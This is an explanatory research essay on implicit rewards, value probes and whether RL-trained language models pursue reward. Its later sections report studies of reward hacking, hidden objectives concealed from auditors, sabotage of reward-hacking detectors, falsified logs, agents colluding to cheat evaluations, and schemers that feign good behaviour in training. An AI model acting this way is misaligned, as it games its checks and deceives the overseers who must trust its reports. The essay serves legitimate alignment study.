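The ratios don't determine how the developer distributed the reward across steps. Giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer would lead to the same optimal policy as giving the log-ratios in the table as step rewards. This follows from the shaping theorem, with the soft value as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues also point out that any language model is optimal in this sense for some reward, though perhaps a very irregular one.

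"From r to Q*" looks for token-level advantages in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job interview, the researchers changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios between the trained and reference models were low on the altered words and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from choices between whole summaries. The paper illustrates this with a few examples and does not measure how often it happens.

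Their test of search was more quantitative. If the policy's probabilities already contain values, searching for a likely answer should work like a search guided by a value model. A beam search that kept five partial summaries raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to the human-preferred one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell again, as happens when a search exploits the errors of a learned reward.

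### When the policy isn't optimal

These identities require a policy that has reached the optimum of reward minus the KL penalty, and a reference model whose probabilities are known. Getting the scale of the implied reward right also requires knowing the penalty strength $\beta$. Real training often meets none of these conditions exactly. It usually stops before the optimum, and training with a verifier often has no KL penalty. GRPO's penalty has a different optimum, so the same log-ratio has a different meaning under GRPO.

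Without a penalty, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whichever correct answers it prefers, so the log-ratios depend on the path training took. Suppose a model trained this way opens with A 99% of the time and finishes correctly 99% of the time after A. It now hardly ever opens with B, so its behaviour after B stays as it was.

| Answer | Verifier's reward | Total log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
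| A, correct ending | 1 | +0.9 |
| A, wrong ending | 0 | −2.3 |
| B, correct ending | 1 | −3.9 |
| B, wrong ending | 0 | −3.9 |

The implied reward is higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one, and no choice of $\beta$ changes the order. It is also the same for the two endings after B. Early stopping with a penalty causes the same kind of error, because the probabilities of steps that the policy has rarely sampled are still close to their reference values.

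*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tested the log-ratio as a step score on three trained models. After each paragraph, a model wrote four candidate continuations, and a program kept the one with the highest ratio of trained-model to base-model probability. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 63.5%, compared with 66.1% for choosing a candidate at random. Most of the deficit came from one model, and the other two scored within half a point of random choice. One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose base model is probably a poor stand-in for the reference model used in its later training.

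Even training that fits the log-ratio directly doesn't make it a dependable reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, data and loss. In each pair, one model computed its score from the log-ratio and the other from a linear output on the hidden state. Across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the log-ratio version ranked paraphrased or translated answers less accurately than the other. When trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, it did as well or better. Their analysis attributes the weakness to the log-ratio's dependence on wording, because raising it for one answer may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a paraphrase of that answer.

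Razin and colleagues also showed that a model can recognize correct answers it cannot write, which disproves a natural explanation for the log-ratio's poor performance. The log-ratio can separate correct from wrong answers by a margin $\delta$ without making correct answers more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as they were under the reference model. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, a margin of 1 at $\beta = 1$ requires a rate of no more than 2.7 in a billion. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. After training, a 1-billion-parameter model told correct routes from wrong ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs but never wrote a correct route itself.

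### A reward from the logits alone

Some researchers recover a reward without a reference model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an "endogenous reward" that they calculate from the logits, the raw scores that a language model turns into token probabilities. If the training text came from near-optimal experts, the logits $\ell(s,a)$ can serve as optimal action values. The reward for a token is then its logit minus the soft value of the next prefix:

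$$r(s_t,a_t) = \ell(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{\ell(s,a)}.$$

The intermediate values cancel over a complete answer, so the answer's total endogenous reward is its log-probability under the model plus a constant for the prompt. In the running example, the original model opens with A and ends correctly 40% of the time, and opens with B and ends wrongly 40% of the time. If each case is a single answer, both answers get the same reward. The assumption of expert text fails here, since an expert wouldn't be wrong half the time.

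Training on such a reward favours safe and common wording, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls a triviality bias. Its method compares a specialist model with a general one and adds a correction that depends on the token's probability.

The rewards of single tokens are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit at one prefix shifts reward between neighbouring tokens without changing the model's behaviour, and ordinary training on next-token prediction doesn't determine that number. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) add a term to the training loss that ties successive values together, which makes the extracted rewards more meaningful.

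An older approach fits a new reward function to a trained model's outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this for a model trained on human feedback, using a loss that penalizes the fitted reward more heavily when it ranks toxic text above non-toxic text. Because this loss uses the analyst's toxicity labels, a fitted reward that scores toxic text lower reflects those labels as well as the model's outputs.

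### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

The policy's hidden states may contain predictions of success that don't show in its output probabilities. Researchers look for them by training a probe, a small network that reads a frozen model's hidden states and predicts some quantity. A value head works the same way, except that the underlying network usually trains along with it.

Xu and colleagues trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether its answer would be correct. They then removed the hidden-state coordinates to which a probe gave the least weight and tested its predictions from the question alone, before the model had written anything. The predictions hardly got worse when less than 1% of the coordinates were left. Xu and colleagues call the remaining coordinates value neurons, by analogy with cells in animal brains.

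The probes' predictions were only modestly good. Across four models and two test sets, their AUC averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the model's own stated confidence. On the smallest model, question length did better than the probe on both test sets. The comparison also slightly favours the probes, because their scores come from the best-performing number of inputs. A prediction made before the answer begins is the same for every attempt at a problem. After the last token, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

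"Dopamine" neurons predict changes in value. Xu and colleagues estimated the chance of success at each paragraph break by sampling completions, and trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph had changed that chance. In their examples, one coordinate in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Averaged over all layers of one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.28, even though the test included only changes larger than 0.3. Choosing among four candidate paragraphs with the best layer's probe still reached 72.3% on MATH500, about six points better than choosing at random.

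Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons matter to the model by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The intact model scored 75.2% on MATH500. The table gives its accuracy after zeroing the same number of coordinates chosen in different ways. Wanda is a standard method for ranking the importance of weights, and the next-token neurons come from a probe trained on next-token prediction.

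| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing value neurons in the second layer also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons might be specific to reward.

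A simpler explanation may be that a worked solution has far more tokens than a factual answer, so small damage has more chances to spoil it. If the damage caused a fatal mistake at one token in 500, it would ruin 45% of 300-token solutions and 1% of five-token answers, regardless of what the damaged coordinates represent.

Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two confounds. Probes trained on different samples of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. The overlap would matter because zeroing a coordinate that is normally large disrupts everything that depends on it. They zeroed several known kinds of exceptional coordinates in the second layer, and one kind lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for value neurons. This reduces the second concern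 but doesn't rule it out. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but don't report its results.

Many of the same neurons appear to be present before reinforcement learning. When 1% of neurons were selected in each model, the set from the Qwen base model shared about 44% of its members with the set from either of two models trained from it, compared with 1% expected by chance. If these neurons do represent expected success, pre-training created much of that representation without a verifier's reward or a critic.

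### How much probes can read

Evidence from other probes is mixed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as the models solved hard maths problems. They prove that the output of a probe trained on final outcomes approaches the value of each prefix if the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that bears on success. Their probe had an AUC of 0.81 at both sizes, while a classifier using only eleven simple text features, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

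The probe was worse at distinguishing how answers had failed. Subhnil and colleagues used sampled completions to find solutions with a fatal step, after which the model almost never recovered. At the larger size, the probe gave 81% of these failed solutions at least an even chance of being correct, compared with 47% of wrong solutions that had remained recoverable throughout. A second probe, with different labels and a different design, used the same hidden states but ranked the two groups in the opposite order. A probe's ranking may therefore depend more on the probe's training than on the model.

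No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the solution's length and guessed a point late in it. A probe trained on measured success rates had a larger average error at single steps than always predicting zero. These results fit poorly with the dopamine neurons that Xu and colleagues reported, but the two papers used different models and layers, and Xu and colleagues left out small changes in value. Subhnil and colleagues warn that their labels were noisy, and that for about half the solutions the hidden state stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

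Early in an answer, hidden states can contain more information about whether it will succeed than simple text features do. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens, among answers that had not yet stated a result, a probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier. A fine-tuned language model given the same text did better than both of these text baselines, and the hidden states had no clear advantage over it across questions. The hidden states still carried some signal when two answers to the same question were compared, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

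More reasoning can make value information harder to extract. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with an AUC of 0.64 at the high reasoning setting. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76, so the model still encoded information that the linear probe missed.

### Predicting success and aiming at it

A system can predict success without using the prediction to choose what to do. A critic, for example, estimates the reward at every token but doesn't choose any tokens. Similarly, a hidden state that predicts success might have no effect on the next token, or might only make the model more likely to write "let me check".

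The log-ratios, by contrast, do concern choices, because they measure how much training has changed the probability of each one. But they can be the same whether the policy compares the prospects of A and B or has only learned a habit of writing A, just as the three solvers in section one could have the same training rewards.

A model may also fail to use information in its hidden states. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Gekhman and co-workers, who found cases where a model's internal representations ranked the correct answer to a factual question highest, yet the model consistently failed to give that answer.

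To show that a model picks steps by their predicted success, an experimenter would have to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes. In the running example, the experimenter could raise the internal estimate for B above that for A, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone. The model should then switch to B if it picks steps by their predicted success, but not if it writes A out of habit. Zeroing value neurons doesn't test this, because it removes information without making one step look better than another. Xu and colleagues list targeted steering of the neurons as future work.

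The closest existing result is negative. According to Subhnil and colleagues, Yuan and co-workers (2026) shifted the hidden states of two instruction-tuned models along a direction found by a correctness probe, but this didn't consistently improve accuracy. Yuan and co-workers concluded that the signal is diagnostic. However, accuracy is an indirect measure, because a model that chose its steps by predicted success could get worse if the intervention made its predictions false. A better measure would be whether the model's choice of steps followed the altered predictions. That would also bear on whether such a representation amounts to a goal.

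## Whether the trained model pursues the reward, the value or neither

Knowing a model's training objective, or finding a hidden state that predicts success, is not enough to tell what goal, if any, the finished model pursues. Some researchers hold that reward only shapes a model's habits and aims. Others think an agent's desires lie in its learned values, or expect strong enough training to produce models that seek reward itself. The dispute has lasted partly because these researchers often have different kinds of system in mind.

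### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against the common assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. If the agent normally gets reward by eating pizza, a reward optimizer would give up the pizza to keep the reward.

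His argument starts from what reward does in a policy gradient. Reward sets the size and sign of an update, which strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the robot's ability to recognize rubbish and the movements that pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, and that pressing it would make further pressing more likely. But the robot has not so far made choices in order to be updated, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button.

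Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a model that aims at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

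Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it tries every action in every situation. A person who met this assumption would have to try every drug. Real agents don't explore this way, and an agent that already has other aims has a reason to avoid experiences that would replace those aims.

Suppose the model in the running example has a third opening, C, which tampers with the verifier so that any answer earns 1. The policy with the highest expected reward always opens with C. But a policy gradient can reinforce C only after the model has written it. If the probability of C is one in a billion, a run of 100,000 answers has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. So although the training objective is expected reward, the run will almost certainly produce a model that solves problems and never tampers.

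The argument is weaker for a model that already considers such moves. Language models are trained on text about graders, rewards and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. If C has a probability of one in a thousand, the same run contains about 100 examples of it, all with full reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this effect of pre-training. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did before, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

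How fast a rare cheat spreads also depends on the algorithm. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, but one of its 64 answers earns a reward by cheating. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 for a correct answer to a problem the model solves half the time. RLOO gives the same two answers advantages of 1 and about 0.5. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it reinforces cheats especially strongly on problems the model can't otherwise solve, even though both methods use the same verifier and no critic.

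### Agents that consult their values

Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Other methods choose actions by their learned value. In Q-learning, for example, a network estimates the value of each available action, and the agent normally takes the one with the highest estimate. Such an agent seems to maximize expected reward by construction.

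The agent maximizes its own estimate of value. For actions it has tried often, the estimate may be close to the true value. For an action it has never tried, such as pressing the button, the estimate depends on how the network generalizes, and it could be low even if the action would bring a huge reward. The objection applies better to an agent that plans with the reward function itself, calculating the reward of each imagined outcome and choosing the best. A simple example is a program that samples many answers from a language model and submits one that its verifier accepts, though the model itself need not have that aim.

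Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has developed the value-based view in detail. His agents have a world model that predicts what a plan will lead to, a planner that proposes plans, and a critic that scores them. In one example, an agent considers picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will end in candy, and the critic gives eating candy a high score because it has preceded reward before. The agent acts on the plans with the highest scores, so the critic's scores function as its desires. Reward affects the agent only occasionally, by updating the critic.

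The critic may then learn to value something other than what the developers wanted. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a hypothetical chatbot of this kind, trained on human ratings. Raters mark down statements they recognize as false, so the critic could learn to favour text that agrees with the chatbot's own beliefs, which would be a form of honesty. But it could also learn to favour text that agrees with the user's beliefs. This second value is about as simple to compute and predicts the ratings better, because raters miss falsehoods they believe and sometimes mark down true statements they think are false. Training the critic to predict reward more accurately would therefore make it less honest.

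Byrnes first described the danger as a value function that might differ from the reward function. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that the two should differ, because a correct value function is the solution to the planning problem that the reward sets. For example, if an agent earns reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent is about to slide down. Byrnes accepted the correction. A critic should therefore be judged by whether it predicts total future reward.

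Whether a critic's values act as desires for ends or for means depends on how the agent responds when the reward changes. If the verifier in the running example began to reward wrong answers, an agent that recalculated the consequences would soon stop favouring opening A. An agent that relied on a stored score of 0.8 would keep choosing A until new experience corrected the score. If the critic were frozen, the score would never be corrected, and the agent would keep choosing A as if it were an end in itself, even though the score began as an estimate of A's value as a means.

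Another objection is that a sophisticated agent might learn to trust its world model's explicit judgements about which plans serve its goals. The critic would then only pass on these judgements, and the important choices would depend on goals the agent had attributed to itself. Byrnes replies that an explicit goal still motivates an agent only if the critic scores it favourably. He says that if he declared his utility to be the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, the idea of increasing it would not motivate him. This reply is plausible for an arbitrary goal but less decisive for one that resembles what earned reward in the past, because the critic might score several interpretations of that goal equally well.

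### A critic that is absent when the model runs

These arguments apply only partly to ordinary language models, because any critic used in training is normally removed before they are deployed. *What Values May an AI Learn?* itself notes that current language models have no separate critic and that they begin by generalizing from human reasoning. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes between learning from feedback and choosing actions. Once training has ended, the model only chooses actions, so it can't consult a critic that was used only for learning.

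A critic that is discarded after training can still have influenced the policy's habits. If PPO bootstraps heavily from a faulty critic that rates opening B at 0.9 when B succeeds 20% of the time, the model may go on writing B after the critic is gone. The critic's mistake would then have caused the model's preference for B, but the model would not need an estimate of B's value to keep that preference. If a developer instead keeps the critic and has a search program pick the opening with the highest value, the system chooses B every time and therefore succeeds only 20% of the time. In that system the critic's values act somewhat like desires, even if its errors had no effect on the policy's training.

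The policy could also have learned to evaluate its options internally. In lecture slides, de Font Reaulx cites evidence for "valuationism", a theory by Sripada (2025) on which simple representations of expected value guide how minds behave. The value neurons reported in language models might play this role, but nobody has shown that they guide the choice between steps. Training against a frozen critic, as in RFPO, also doesn't show whether the policy evaluates its options internally. The critic determines which answers training reinforces, and the policy may learn to produce those kinds of answers without learning to predict the critic's score.

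For most language models, the idea that desires reside in the critic is at best an analogy for something inside the policy. Turner's argument applies more directly because it concerns the updates that language models undergo.

### Several goals that fit the same rewards

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) examines which patterns in a model lead to behaviour that makes training strengthen those patterns, rather than whether reward is the target. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result. They use the word to predict behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms inside the network.

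In their simplified account of a coding model, reward alone determines which patterns gain influence, and three kinds of motivation can fit the training equally well:

- A reward-seeker tries to get reward. More broadly, a fitness-seeker tries to obtain reward, influence after deployment, or something else close to the cause of being selected.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as long-term power, and behaves well in training so that it will survive to pursue it.
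- A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives and habits that together earn the highest reward. One drive might be to pass tests, another to please a reward model.

A model that pursues the reward, one that pursues the value and one that pursues neither can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Training often puts the aim that developers intended at a disadvantage, because rewards contain errors. For example, a model whose only aim is to write correct code loses reward whenever a faulty test accepts only a wrong answer.

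The running example illustrates the size of this disadvantage. Suppose 2% of the problems have a faulty check. On these problems, a model that aims to pass the check earns 1 and a model that aims to be correct earns 0. On all other problems, they earn the same. If a policy acts on each aim half the time, and one weight controls the choice between them, the expected update towards passing the check is $0.25 \times 0.02 = 0.005$. The update towards opening A was 0.15, thirty times larger. The model would therefore learn which steps work long before training separated the two aims. If 20% of the checks were faulty, the update towards passing the check would be ten times as large.

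Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect a real model to have the motivation that best fits its training, because developers stop training well before the optimum and models never try many of the cheats that would increase their reward. The model's starting point also matters, and so does how easily a network can represent each motivation. A general aim such as seeking reward may need fewer parameters than hundreds of separate habits, but a habit is quicker to apply because it requires no reasoning about graders. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which some researchers consider a reason to expect schemers.

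### Whether stronger training favours reward-seeking

The case for reward-seeking rests mainly on the variety of training tasks. In an unfamiliar environment, a model's old habits may earn little reward, but it may be able to work out what the grader will accept. Acting on that knowledge earns reward, and the update strengthens the general aim of getting reward along with the particular solution. If a model trains in 100 environments with different graders, a habit suited to one environment is reinforced only there, while a tendency to find out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models learning general patterns of text because each memorized passage helps with only one text.

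This fills a gap in Turner's argument. Pursuing red objects works as well as pursuing reward only while the two always occur together. Training on a wide range of tasks breaks most such pairings, but doing what the grader rewards still leads to reward on every task. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, but added that the same training would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

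However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward. With one reward model and one way of running tests, a model with two or three separate drives could earn nearly all the available reward, so training would not favour a more general aim. Early training can also affect what a model tries later. If early penalties teach it to avoid some way of cheating, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

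Developers also test models before releasing them, which adds a second round of selection. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward accepts, so the developers learn of the problem. A schemer (a model that seeks influence after deployment) has a reason to refuse. Such tests can therefore remove reward-seekers while leaving schemers, which are more dangerous, in place.

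*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up by the same author, calls reflection the original post's most important omission. A model that reasons about its own aims may revise them in ways that its rewards don't explain.

### Experiments on what models pursue

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately built a model that tries to please reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited the five held-out biases, which it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. This shows that it had learned to apply its beliefs about what reward models prefer, not just a separate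 habit for each trained bias.

The researchers set out to create such an aim, so the experiment shows that training can produce one, but not that ordinary training does. They also asked four teams to find the hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model documents about ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for instance by ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. It also began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. When asked to help write code for detecting reward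 hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers then added a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour on other tasks fell by 75–90%. The checks and rewards were unchanged, but training now made cheating more likely in a context that included the new instruction. Under the original prompt, an update that strengthens cheating can also strengthen a tendency to defy the developers, whereas the new prompt makes cheating compatible with following instructions.

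This is strong evidence that the reward doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. It is also evidence against explaining every case of reward hacking as a desire for reward, because the model earned nothing by sabotaging a safety tool. Wang and colleagues' survey suggests that training on shortcuts teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't by itself explain why one version of the model misbehaved far more than the other when both learned to exploit the same checks. The size of the effect may be specific to this setting, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model about the cheats.

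Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for reward-seeking in checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 series, in a version without safety training. Nobody had designed the run to produce reward-seeking, which the researchers define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

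To measure how far a model follows the grader's preference over that of OpenAI's leadership, they trained two copies of each checkpoint on fake articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of programming loop and the leadership prefers another. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy used the first style in 70% of programs and the second copy used it in 40%, the measure would be the gap of 30 points. Comparing copies with opposite beliefs helps rule out that the documents merely made one style more familiar. Teaching the beliefs through training documents, rather than stating them in the prompt, also makes it harder for the model to recognize a test.

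Across 14 coding tests, the trained models often sided with the grader against users or developers, and did so more often as the run went on. Results changed little when the tests compared authorities other than the grader, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to anyone the documents described. The effect extended beyond style to whether a model would falsify a log or break a promise, where beliefs about the grader made little difference at an early checkpoint but a large difference at a late one. Separately, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards made it more sensitive to beliefs about the grader on tasks outside that training.

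These results support the view that more reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, although the o3 measurements come from one training run. They don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the study's definition deliberately covers both. They also don't show whether a critic makes a difference, because none of the experiments compared otherwise identical models trained with and without one.

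Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), quoted in a comment on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a more direct intervention. In some coding environments, the model's hidden states often represented being graded when its written output didn't mention it. Most of the time this was a passive expectation, but in some cases the model seemed to act to satisfy the grader. When researchers suppressed the representation, the model showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage and its reward fell, so the representation does affect behavior. The effects were mainly on style and presentation, and the representation was less active in ordinary use than in training.

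Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, likewise concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a security breach seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their scorer worked, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

Some of Turner's critics say reward hacking proves that language models optimize reward. Turner replies that a model which writes the expected outputs into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, and need not care about the reward for passing. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the phrase as shorthand for doing well. Evidence on reward tampering is limited, but it favours him. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model on increasingly serious forms of gaming, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function.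 It did so in fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

The o3 results are harder for him to dismiss, because changing only a model's beliefs about the grader changed its behavior. They still don't show a reward optimizer by his definition, which requires a model to choose reward over completing the task across many situations. A model could follow its grader's preferences in coding but not pursue a reward that came without any grader's approval.
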